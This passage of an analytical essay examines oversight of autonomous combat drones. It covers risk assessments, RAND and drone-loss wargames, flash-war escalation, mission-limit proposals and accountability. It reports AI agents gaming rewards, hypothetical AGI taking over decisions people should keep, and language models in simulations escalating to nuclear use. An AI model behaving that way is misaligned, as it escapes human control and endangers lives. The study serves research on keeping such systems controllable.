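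The base-rate problem is also likely to be worse on the ground. Suppose a valley contains four launchers and 2,000 other lorries, and the software correctly classifies 99.5 per cent of the other lorries. Even if it found all four launchers, it would also label ten other lorries as launchers, so 71 per cent of its target list would be wrong. A commander could require a second sign, such as a radar signal from the same spot, but this would help only if the signal and the image were rarely wrong at the same time.

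A UCAV's movement also makes its settings harder to get right. Planners can route friendly aircraft around a Patriot battery because they know where it is, although they failed to do so for the Tornado. They could likewise set mission limits that confine a UCAV to a fixed area, but civilians and friendly troops would keep moving within that area after take-off.

The battery that shot down the Tornado was almost cut off from its headquarters, and the inquiry thought better communications would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. Armed forces want autonomous UCAVs partly so that they can fight with such poor communications. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force could withdraw the batteries' authority to fire during the war. An air force could similarly stop more UCAVs from taking off, but it might be unable to stop those already in the air if an enemy was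 jamming the link.

A UCAV has an important advantage in that it can usually hold fire without putting lives at risk. A ship's crew may die if they wait too long, which is the main justification for letting their defences fire automatically. It is also why the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 exempts some crewed defences from its special review. Nobody is on board a UCAV, so its commanders can order it to look again from another angle, or to leave if the target remains unclear, and accept that they will sometimes lose the aircraft. The case for waiting is weaker when the launcher in the valley is about to fire at someone else, because people on the ground or in another aircraft could die.

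## A risk assessment and wargames of autonomous forces that do not yet exist

Investigators could learn from errors involving Patriot and Aegis because both systems had been used in combat. Autonomous UCAVs have no combat record, so researchers have relied on models and wargames. One group modelled such an aircraft, along with the people and machines around it, and examined what would happen if parts of that system failed. Others have run wargames in which people play out crises between states that use uncrewed or autonomous forces.

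### Breaking a system on paper

*When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024) assesses an imagined combat aircraft system run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. It uses two methods from human factors research, the study of how people and machines work together.

In the first method, Work Domain Analysis–Broken Nodes, analysts draw the system in five layers. From top to bottom, these are its purposes, the values by which people judge it, the functions it must perform, the processes its equipment makes possible, and the equipment itself. Lines connect each item, or node, to what it supports above and what it relies on below. The analysts then suppose that one node fails and follow the lines to see what else goes wrong.

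In an invented example, an aircraft hunts missile launchers in a valley. To spare civilians, it uses a camera and a recognition program to check who is near a target before firing. If that check fails, the aircraft can still find, track and destroy launchers. It may even destroy more, because it no longer holds fire when a bus pulls up alongside. A headquarters that judged the mission by launchers destroyed would see an improvement, so it also needs a measure of civilian harm that doesn't come from the failed program.

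The second method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork–Broken Links, deals with communication. Analysts map the tasks, the people and machines that carry them out, and the information that passes between them, then cut the links one at a time. Suppose, again hypothetically, that friendly troops are about to enter the valley and headquarters tells the aircraft to stop attacking lorries there. If the message never arrives, the aircraft keeps to its old orders and may attack the troops. If the message arrives but the aircraft's reply is lost, headquarters may hold the troops back for no reason. The troops are in danger if the message is lost and a staff officer assumes that it got through. It would help to have a rule that no troops move until the aircraft has confirmed the order.

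### Five categories of risk

Salmon and colleagues sorted the risks into five categories. *Sub-optimal performance* means the system does its job badly, for example by misidentifying a lorry. *Goal alignment* risks arise when it pursues its goal at the expense of other things people value. *Super-intelligence* risks arise when it becomes so capable that people can no longer manage it. *Enfeeblement* is the loss of human skill through reliance on the machine, which Patriot's crews have already experienced to some degree. *Over-control* could mean either that people restrict the system until it can't do its job or that the system takes over decisions people should keep, and an air force would have to guard against both.

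Salmon and colleagues think that existing defence design processes can manage most performance risks. They want new controls for the other four categories, some on AGI developers, some inside the AGI and some in the wider system of people and organisations. For an aircraft, these might include compulsory outside testing, a built-in limit like the safety monitor on the X-62A, and a law on who may authorise a launch.

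An earlier study, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), used only the broken-nodes method and concluded that the most critical risks come from goal pursuit and super-intelligence, not from poor performance. This ranking needs some caution, because breaking a node can show that a failure would matter but not how often it will happen, and there is no record of AGI failures from which to estimate that. *Applying the "SOTEC" framework of sociotechnical risk analysis* explains that international safety standards separate a hazard, a potential source of harm, from a risk, which also includes the harm's probability and consequences. By that standard, most of what the method produces is a list of hazards, and "most critical" is a judgement about how bad they would be.

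The method also has trouble with failures that cause harm only in combination. A model with 60 nodes has 60 single failures, but 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 possible groups of three. At least five things went wrong before Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003, and the same model would have about 5.5 million groups of five. Analysts can examine only a few of these combinations and have to guess which ones to choose. They also can't test the failure of a node that they left out of the model.

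The super-intelligence category is there because Salmon and colleagues chose to imagine AGI. The programs that have flown fighters so far are narrow, and an air force could build an autonomous UCAV without anything like AGI. Goal alignment, however, does not depend on AGI. Salmon and colleagues are probably right that it is new to conventional safety management, but engineers who train dogfighting agents already know a small version of it, where an agent collects its rewards without doing what they wanted. For an air force planning ahead, goal alignment is the most useful part of the study.

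### RAND's crisis in East Asia

Salmon's methods examine one side's system, whereas a wargame adds an opponent who reacts. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China had become the strongest power and the Americans, Japanese and South Koreans were trying to restrain it. Every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether a crisis can escalate at machine speed if decisions happen at machine speed.

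The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, retells the game turn by turn:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from "Laoshi", China's central AI for supporting decisions. It had little effect, because the carrier was not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched.
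3. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could see no point in this, and the blockade failed.
4. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their autonomous aircraft. They responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game.
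6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range, and China declared victory. Had the game continued, the American side would have considered attacking China's carriers.

Wong recalls that the first human deaths in the game "really raised the temperature". Her team had speculated beforehand about a world in which robots destroyed each other and nobody cared, but the game escalated beyond that.

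RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the turn-by-turn account suggests that the machines did more damage by being hard to understand than by being fast. The largest steps, such as sinking the submarine and attacking the fleets, look like decisions by people who had time to think. The Americans could not tell what the one-ship blockade meant, so they could not tell what would satisfy China or provoke it. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals of a wish to de-escalate.

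An air force could have the same difficulty with its own aircraft. Air Combat Command, which prepares American combat air units, has drafted flying manuals for the new collaborative jets. But according to an article in War on the Rocks, operators still have no guidance on how to judge whether an agent that surprises them is "smart or broken". A general who sees an autonomous UCAV do something odd would have to make that judgement from much further away.

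RAND's team also examined how escalation depends on whether people or machines make the decisions and which of them are in harm's way. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary, escalation is least likely when people decide and machines are in harm's way, which was mostly the American and Japanese position, and most likely when machines decide and people are in harm's way, as on the Chinese side. Yet the safer arrangement left the Americans and Japanese reacting to China, which chose when to escalate. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep people in the decision, because a government that fears losing the initiative has a reason to hand more decisions to machines.

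All this comes from one game, and different players might have acted differently in the second turn. The game is good evidence that such a sequence is plausible, but it provides no evidence of how likely the sequence is. Without a parallel game in which nobody had autonomous weapons, any estimate of how much of the escalation came from the machines is a guess.

### The loss of an aircraft with nobody on board

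In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran parallel games with 28 people who had military experience, randomly assigned to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a crisis. Katunia, an invented country, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, its neighbour and an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 Predator drone. The other three, given an otherwise identical scenario, learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

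| What the team recommended or discussed | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| An operation to recover the wreckage or the dead | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| A wish to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| A wish to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Fear that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Fear of looking weak | 3 | 2 |

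The drone teams chose measures such as a diplomatic protest, a threat of sanctions or a show of force. Some of their members joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel in a game where the crew died said the gloves were off. Even so, the teams that chose strikes tried to limit them. One picked a single missile launcher and planned to hit it from friendly airspace.

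Lin-Greenberg does not claim statistical proof from only seven games, but the split is hard to attribute to luck. If three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three crewed teams is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent. He also surveyed 158 American officers on a similar scenario, offering five responses from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

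Real incidents fit the pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed rebels whom Turkey supported. In 2019, after Iran destroyed a U.S. Navy drone worth $130 million, the United States replied with a cyberattack, and President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. The much heavier Reaper losses over Iran this year aren't a comparable test, because the United States and Iran were already at war.

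This restraint has two drawbacks. First, shooting down drones becomes more attractive to an opponent who expects only a mild response, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame. Something similar happened in RAND's game, where China attacked uncrewed ships and aircraft, apparently at low risk, until its opponents sank a crewed submarine. Second, the side that sends the drones faces a moral hazard. At a talk reported in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg said that leaders use force more readily when none of their own people are in danger. He expects more frequent conflicts of generally lower intensity, and in his book, also titled *The Remote Revolution* (2025), he argues that each is less likely to grow into a larger one.

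The expected number of wars is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one grows into a war. If uncrewed aircraft halve that chance but double the number of incidents, the expected number of wars stays the same. If they halve the chance but triple the incidents, it rises by half. Nobody has measured either factor well enough to calculate the actual effect.

Lin-Greenberg's drone was also unarmed, and people were flying it. His results apply to an autonomous UCAV that an enemy shoots down, but they provide very little evidence about one that kills someone. In that case, the aircraft's owner has lost nobody and may feel calm, but the other side has lost people. It might accept the explanation that the software made a mistake, or it might think this was a convenient lie. In his wargames, one of the drone teams planned to send fighters to escort the next drones, which would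 have put American pilots back within range of the same missiles.

### Could machines start a war before leaders notice?

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made the best-known argument about machine speed. In their scenario, two hostile states keep autonomous weapons close to each other in a crisis. Each could lose its weapons if it hesitated, so each programs them to respond to an attack at once. Neither can test its software against the other's, because both keep theirs secret. A software fault, or a glint of sunlight that a sensor mistakes for a missile launch, might then set off an exchange of fire that neither government ordered. The fighting could spread before anyone in authority understood what was happening.

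CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* uses the term "flash wars" by analogy with flash crashes on financial markets, where trading programs react to each other. In May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a market crash, unlike a war, costs only money. A missile strike also can't be reversed, whereas exchanges could cancel some of the May 2010 trades.

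A simple model helps show when such an exchange would grow. Let r be the average number of shots that each shot provokes. After a single first shot, the nth round of replies contains rⁿ shots on average. If r is 0.5, the exchange dies out after about two shots in total. If r is 1.5, the tenth round has about 58. With 30 seconds for each round, most of it missile flight time, ten rounds would take five minutes, which might be too short for a head of government to get to a telephone.

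Two features of the same model count against Altmann and Sauer's argument. Aircraft carry few missiles, and missiles take time to arrive, so a battle has limits that a market does not. If each side had eight jets with two missiles each, an exchange with r at 1.5 would use up all 32 missiles in about three minutes. The two governments would then have lost up to 16 uncrewed aircraft between them, and if Lin-Greenberg is right, there would be some chance that they would not escalate further. RAND's game suggests that the danger is much greater if a crewed ship or aircraft is within reach.

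The other reply is that governments choose r. They could order their aircraft to leave instead of firing back, and accept losing some. This is a good reply in calm conditions, but leaders in a crisis may want the opposite. Players in RAND's wargame put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a speculative scenario, involving millions of drones, in which the same temptation leads governments to write tougher and tougher rules into their border fleets, until one violation triggers the next and leaders can't back down without looking weak.

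Some scholars think that automation could make crises more stable. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites several of them and studies a related question about nuclear weapons. It concludes that leaders can make a nuclear threat more credible by automating it, because a computer would carry out the threat even if doing so were ruinous. A credible threat may well deter an attack, but this one is credible because the leader has given up the chance to reconsider, which everyone would need after a false alarm.

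Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that a human supervisor with the power to stop the aircraft ends up rubber-stamping its decisions, because machines act faster than people can think. This is an advocacy group's view, though Patriot's record gives it some support. Rules that work without a supervisor may be more promising. Breaking Defense reported on a tabletop game, run by two American think tanks, about encounters between uncrewed American and Chinese aircraft and ships. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused or broke them, because doing so was still the best way to avoid accidents and escalation driven by algorithms.

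Altmann and Sauer make a strong case that a clash could begin without orders. Escalation from a clash to a war is less certain, because it probably requires either human deaths or leaders who have decided in advance to treat the loss of machines like the loss of people.

### Wargames with AI players

Much of the newer experimental work has language models play the leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which Rivera and colleagues had five models make decisions for imaginary nations. Their options included trade agreements, messages, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. More recently, Kenneth Payne found that AI players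 used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of his simulated crises.

League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected the same result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but did not find it. They put two nuclear-armed AI players, Red and Blue, into a border crisis. The players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

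They suspect that the goal made the difference, not an aggressive tendency in the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. Repeating a game many times with one model would not settle the question either, since every copy has the same biases. The claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that military AI systems "consistently" recommend more aggressive actions than human strategists is therefore too strong.

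None of these models flew an aircraft, and the agents that do are a different kind of program. But a government might ask a language model what limits to set for an autonomous UCAV, much as China's players relied on their AI for the blockade. If League and Dawson are right about goals, the wording of the question could change the model's advice from seeking a way out to attacking. They estimate that a few hundred runs of one scenario, with one fixed version of one model, would be enough to start separating the effect of the goal from the effect of the menu.

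## Proposals to control the mission instead of each shot

A person has to approve the limits for an autonomous UCAV and answer for the result, whether a staff officer or a language model drafts them. Since 2015, lawyers, philosophers and government advisers have proposed several ways to do this. They agree that people can exercise some control before a weapon goes into action, but disagree on whether that control can replace a decision about each attack.

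People can approve individual shots without thinking, which is one reason to look beyond them. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation in Geneva, which argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises little or no judgement. The paper contrasts direct control, such as the power to override a machine, with indirect control, which comes from designing and testing the machine until people can trust its performance. The Patriot missile system's record supports the delegation's point, but people would not necessarily think harder about a mission than about a shot.

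### The Dutch "wider loop"

In 2015 two councils that advise the Dutch government, the AIV on foreign affairs and the CAVV on international law, made the best-known case for judging control over the whole mission. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) distinguishes a "narrow loop", in which someone or something selects and attacks a target, from a "wider loop" that takes in all of military targeting. The wider loop has six steps:

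1. Commanders set their objectives.
2. Staff develop and rank targets.
3. They analyse which weapons would suit.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces.
5. Units plan and carry out the mission.
6. Staff assess the result.

A weapon could operate without people in the narrow loop and still be under meaningful human control, because people would have decided where to send it and what it could attack. The councils defined an autonomous weapon as one whose attack nobody can stop after launch. Some people wanted commanders to see the target area throughout an attack. The councils replied that people have used weapons without such a view since the invention of the catapult.

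They required that whoever decides make a conscious choice, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings, and that the weapon have gone through realistic tests. They said commanders should use the weapon only when almost certain that its use will not break the law of armed conflict, and never when the harm to civilians cannot be estimated.

These conditions provide most of the restriction, because almost any weapon would pass the wider-loop test alone. Even a landmine would pass, since somebody decides where to lay it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) call the Dutch approach "overly permissive" because it locates control at the planning stage. They also doubt that one formula can suit every weapon and every use. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law, describes meaningful human control as "little more than an empty box" until someone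 defines what people must do.

The councils had asked for a review after five years, and that review changed their position. AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2021) calls for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons and for rules on semi-autonomous ones, which remain under some human control. It recommends human control at every stage, from design to use. For example, buyers should check what a developer has done to keep operators from trusting the machine too readily.

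In 2015 the councils accepted that a lawful attack might be impossible to stop, but by 2021 they were describing weapons "without the possibility of human intervention" as unlawful. If they meant all such weapons, an autonomous UCAV might become unlawful once an enemy jammed its recall link. But the 2021 sentence also mentions weapons that teach themselves new rules, so the councils may have meant only those.

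### Control before, during and after an attack

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) divide control into three stages. Before a war, designers and buyers make the weapon predictable and reliable, and armed forces train the people who will use it. During the war, commanders match the weapon to a particular situation. Afterwards, a system of accountability identifies who was responsible for any wrong, and the prospect of being held responsible makes people more careful in the earlier stages.

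This model allows strategic-level oversight, but not as a replacement for control of attacks. Roff and Moyes hold that an order at the strategic or operational level never counts as control over an attack. In their view, a weapon may not go from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to, and a person must make a legal judgement about each attack. They base this on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which places duties of care on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems international law and meaningful human control* names Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as strong supporters of human control over individual attacks.

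But the law does not specify how large one attack can be. Roff and Moyes accept that an attack can include several uses of force against several objects, and that it is unclear how close together those must be or how long an attack can last. Sending an aircraft to destroy four launchers parked in one field within ten minutes looks like a single attack, but sending it to hunt across a province for four hours does not. Roff and Moyes warn that armed forces could stretch the word "attack" to cover whatever their machines can do, until the legal duty means very little. Much of their disagreement with the Dutch councils would disappear if missions were small enough.

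The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, propose limits on how a force uses a weapon, such as the types of target, the area and the duration, in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). Planners can also control the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out of a marked zone, and can require that someone supervises the weapon and is able to step in.

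The British organisation Article 36, which Moyes runs, had reached a similar view of the risks. As AIV and CAVV summarised it in 2015, human control weakens when a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with a broader description of its targets, or among more people and objects that fit the description. A weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus.

### Advance control directives

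*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording such limits in an "advance control directive". The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, which a patient can sign to say which treatments to give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. A commander would similarly say in advance what a machine may and may not do when no person can follow events. The machine may be too fast to follow, or so slow that its supervisors stop paying attention, or there may be too many machines operating at once.

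A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and experienced operators. They would run the mission many times in simulation, slowing down fast events and speeding up dull ones until a person could judge each decision. Devitt lists nine things for the directive to include:

- what the machine can do and where it is vulnerable
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
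- the missions it may carry out, and their limits
- the legal and policy rules
- the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk
- who answers for which behaviour
- safety procedures
- what to do with a damaged machine
- what records it must keep

The commander who signs the directive needs to know the machine in detail, while more senior leaders need a summary of its main decision points and limits. The first directive for a new weapon might take a lot of work, but Devitt expects armed forces to build a library of directives and update it from tests. She claims that if an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, a directive should record why, but she does not say which uses of force a directive could lawfully permit.

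The comparison's main weakness is that advance care directives have worked poorly in medicine, as Devitt acknowledges. After more than 40 years, there is plenty of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions and will not change its mind. This addresses the problem of patients changing their minds, but not the problem of unforeseen circumstances. She offers no trial of a directive for machines, so the idea remains untested.

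More recent writers are less willing to give up human approval of each shot. In the "synthesized command" model that INSS published in 2025, software designers, mission commanders and field supervisors share oversight. Commanders define the mission and its ethical boundaries, and supervisors stay in contact so that they can halt the system. Intelligence gathering can be largely autonomous, but engaging a target still needs immediate human approval. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, also keeps a person as the final decision-maker. *Stop Saying "AI"* gives mission limits more weight, arguing that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context and restrictions than on the system itself.

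### A mission from authorisation to review

These proposals are similar enough to combine into one procedure, although their proponents would disagree about how much it could permit. Suppose a government at war wants to destroy missile launchers that the enemy is hiding in a 400-square-kilometre valley near a frontier. It has an autonomous UCAV with eight small missiles.

1. **Political authorisation.** The government decides whether this type of aircraft may fight in this war, against what, and on which side of the frontier. Ministers need to know what the strikes are meant to achieve, how the neighbouring country might react to a mistake, and how many mistakes to expect. In the Australian system that Devitt describes, the government approves the deployment and gives strategic guidance before it.

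2. **Mission limits.** A commander and the expert team permit attacks on launchers only, inside the valley, from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m., with no shot near a building. They need to know how often the current software mistakes an ordinary lorry for a launcher, how many lorries use the valley at night, and where people live. The commander signs the limits.

3. **Launch decision.** The officer with authority to launch checks whether the limits still fit the facts. This requires fresh pictures of the valley, the positions of friendly troops, and confirmation that nobody has updated the software since the tests. Roff and Moyes likewise want a person to start the process while the information behind it is still relevant. The officer must be free to refuse.

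4. **Monitoring.** A supervisor in an operations centre follows the aircraft's position, its shots and their results, as far as the link allows. The supervisor also needs news that the aircraft cannot detect, such as a ceasefire or a column of refugees on its way to the valley.

5. **Recall or expiry.** The supervisor can order the aircraft home without asking anyone more senior, and needs a list of events that require it. If no order gets through, permission to fire ends at 5 a.m. by the aircraft's own clock.

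6. **Review afterwards.** The aircraft hands over its records when the link returns. Investigators outside the chain of command need the sensor data for every shot, the signed limits and the exact software version. They also need a sample of the lorries that the aircraft decided not to attack, since a string of near misses would be a warning. Senior command then decides whether the aircraft may fly again.

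The Dutch councils cited a practical obstacle to such reviews in 2015. Philip Alston, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, had found that existing unmanned weapons did not store the information an investigator would need. He wanted every unmanned weapon to record it, regardless of its autonomy. The records may still be lost if the enemy shoots down an autonomous UCAV.

### What a smaller area or a shorter mission achieves

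A commander can estimate how many wrong targets the aircraft will attack:

expected wrongful engagements = contacts met × share that are not lawful targets × misidentification rate

The misidentification rate is the share of non-targets that the software labels as targets. If the aircraft meets 400 vehicles in four hours, 99 per cent of them are not launchers, and the software mislabels 0.5 per cent of those, the result is about two wrongful engagements (400 × 0.99 × 0.005). The table assumes that the number of vehicles met falls in proportion to the area and the time.

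| Mission limits | Vehicles met | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km², four hours | 400 | 1.98 | 86% |
| 200 km², four hours | 200 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 400 km², two hours | 200 | 0.99 | 63% |
| 200 km², two hours | 100 | 0.50 | 39% |

In practice, halving the time may prevent fewer wrongful engagements than halving the area. If 300 of the 400 vehicles were parked in the valley from the start and the aircraft saw them all in its first two hours, halving the time would reduce only the number of passing vehicles it met. The aircraft would meet 350 vehicles instead of 400, and the expected number of wrongful engagements would drop to 1.7.

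A smaller area does not make the aircraft more accurate either. In the full valley, it might destroy all four launchers and attack two other vehicles, so a third of its engagements would be wrongful. In half the valley, it might destroy two launchers and attack one other vehicle, which is still a third. Planners can lower that share if they know which half has more launchers relative to other vehicles. If the northern half held three of the launchers and only a quarter of the other vehicles, the aircraft would make three correct engagements and an average of half a wrongful one, so about 14 per cent would be wrongful.

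A limit on missiles caps the number of wrongful engagements however bad the software is, since an aircraft with two missiles cannot make more than two. The area and time limits reduce the expected number of errors, but the true number could still be high if the software is worse than its tests suggested. A commander who distrusts the test results therefore has a good reason to send the aircraft out with half its usual missiles.

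Showing that the software is accurate enough would also take a lot of testing. For the expected number of wrongful engagements over the full mission to fall to 0.1, the software could mislabel only about one vehicle in 4,000. To be 95 per cent confident that it met that standard, testers would have to show it about 12,000 ordinary vehicles and see it make no errors. They might have to repeat the test after every software update.

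The error rate in combat could be very different. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence when the enemy has set up cardboard cut-outs as decoys. Errors may also cluster. If the software mistakes local water tankers for launchers, the aircraft might attack every tanker it meets. The average could stay at two errors per mission, but most missions would have none and a few would have disastrously many.

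The sum also counts an empty lorry and a full bus as one error each. It leaves out civilians killed beside a real launcher, launchers the aircraft fails to find, and the people those launchers later kill. A commander can use it to help compare two sets of limits, but not to determine how many wrongful engagements are acceptable.

### Who answers for a wrongful engagement

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that perhaps nobody could fairly be blamed for wrongful deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, a problem known as the "responsibility gap". The programmers did not choose the target and may have warned that the machine could make mistakes. The commander cannot control or predict what a truly autonomous machine will do. The machine itself cannot be meaningfully punished. Sparrow thought that a just war requires someone to be responsible for wrongful deaths, so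 he concluded that it would be unethical to use such a weapon.

The existing doctrine of command responsibility does not fill the gap. It makes commanders liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish those crimes. AIV and CAVV pointed out in 2015 that a machine is not a subordinate, and that blaming a general for failing to punish a machine makes no sense. The doctrine would still apply to a general who let officers use the aircraft to commit crimes.

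The councils argued instead that responsibility shifts to an earlier decision, so the officer who sends the aircraft into the valley is responsible for that choice. Under Dutch law, an officer who knowingly accepts a substantial risk that the weapon will commit a war crime can be guilty of recklessness. This might include using the weapon in a situation it was not designed for, or giving it to badly trained operators. A long delay between launch and attack would call for more caution and would not excuse the officer. The councils conceded that the International Criminal Court probably requires more than recklessness, which would leave a gap in criminal responsibility at that court, though not in national ones.

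The exposure sum strengthens this argument, because an officer who signed limits carrying a 39 per cent chance of a wrongful engagement could hardly claim that nobody foresaw one. But courts would have to decide whether that risk is "substantial", and mistaking a lorry for a launcher is not automatically a war crime.

Sparrow's objection is therefore much stronger against broad missions than narrow ones. When an aircraft is limited to one type of target in a small area and its error rate has been measured, the commander can foresee what kind of mistake it will make, though not who the victim will be. Sparrow's description of the commander seems about right if the aircraft can roam a province for a day and choose among many kinds of target.

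Some failures would still be impossible to foresee. The Dutch councils suggested in 2021 that states could accept strict responsibility, making them responsible for the damage even if they had taken all reasonable care. States would have to agree to this, and it would help victims more than it would answer Sparrow's argument, since no individual would be to blame.

A signature also creates the opposite danger of blaming someone who had no real choice. Devitt holds that commanders are not morally responsible if others have coerced them or given them only part of the relevant information. Elsewhere in the chapter, she warns about the "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little influence over a complex system absorbs the blame for it. If a colonel has ten minutes to sign a directive that engineers spent six months writing, investigators will know who signed it, but the colonel may not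 have understood it well enough to deserve the blame.

### When the facts change after launch

Commanders choose mission limits using what they know before take-off. Once the aircraft is flying, a family may drive into the valley to escape fighting elsewhere, or friendly troops may capture a launcher and start to tow it away. The people who learn of such a change may be unable to contact the aircraft.

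Giving permission for shorter periods reduces this risk. If the chance of a change that should stop the mission is 5 per cent each hour, it is about 26 per cent over six hours. The aircraft can also check for some changes itself. In Devitt's scheme, it compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in its directive, so a commander could order it to hold fire when nothing matches. This might work for a crowd on the road, but the aircraft's sensors cannot detect that two governments have just agreed to a ceasefire.

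More detailed instructions do not always help either. Devitt cites the British attack at Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led to disaster. Soldiers can depart from a plan that has gone wrong, but an aircraft that could do so freely would no longer be bound by its limits. It is safer to let the aircraft depart from the plan only by stopping its attack.

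The Dutch councils' catapult comparison is a weaker reply than it first seems. People have long fired weapons they could not call back, and some cruise missiles fly for hours. But before launching a cruise missile, someone usually chose a specific fixed target, such as a bridge or building. With an autonomous UCAV, the target itself may change after launch.

### Proportionality before take-off

In 2015 AIV and CAVV did not expect machines to make legal judgements on their own for at least another ten years. They concluded that commanders must settle proportionality before they deploy the weapon. The commander then has to judge an attack without knowing when it will happen or who will be nearby. Those ten years have passed, and writers still say that a person must assess proportionality. Devitt describes this as an individual assessment, judged against what a reasonable military commander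 would have decided.

The best reply is to choose missions that require almost no weighing of civilian harm against military gain. A ban on firing when any civilian is in view would rule out few lawful targets on an empty salt flat or among warships far from shipping lanes. In a town, the ban would stop nearly every attack, and a looser rule would require the commander to assign a value to each launcher in advance.

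A commander might lawfully accept some risk to a family in a house near a missile launcher if the launcher is about to fire at a city, but not if the launcher has no missiles left. No one could write a good directive that listed a permitted number of deaths for every such case.

The aircraft could destroy launchers in open country by itself but need a person's approval to attack one near a house. This would preserve much of the military benefit and leave the hardest judgement with someone who can make it. But the aircraft would need a working communications link when it required approval.

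### Recall, approval and the jammed link

The most practical objection to strategic-level oversight is that recalling the aircraft depends on a communications link. A link good enough for a recall is often good enough for a person to approve the aircraft's shots, and if the enemy jams it, the aircraft can receive neither a recall nor an approval. On this view, the power of recall adds little, because it works mainly when the aircraft didn't need to be autonomous.

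The word "often" matters because approval requires sending more data than recall does. An authenticated recall order could be as short as 300 bits, while a picture good enough for someone to judge a lorry might take 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. A very weak link, carrying 300 bits a second, would deliver the order in one second and the picture in about 44 minutes. At 100,000 bits a second, the picture would take eight seconds, and the objection would be right for any target that stays in view that long.

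An aircraft can also receive a recall order without transmitting, while asking for approval requires a signal that may reveal its position. One supervisor can recall fifty aircraft with a single message but cannot carefully review fifty targets at once. These are good reasons to have a recall order even if humans don't approve each shot, although none of them helps when jamming blocks all communication.

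People close enough to the mission can also make decisions without a long-distance link. In one of Visser's invented missions, two F-35 pilots lose contact with headquarters on their way to a strike. They check their fuel, the threats and the risk to civilians, and decide to continue. The cruise missiles they release then refine their own aim. A pilot directing CCA from nearby could make similar decisions over a short-range link, but this would put people back in danger.

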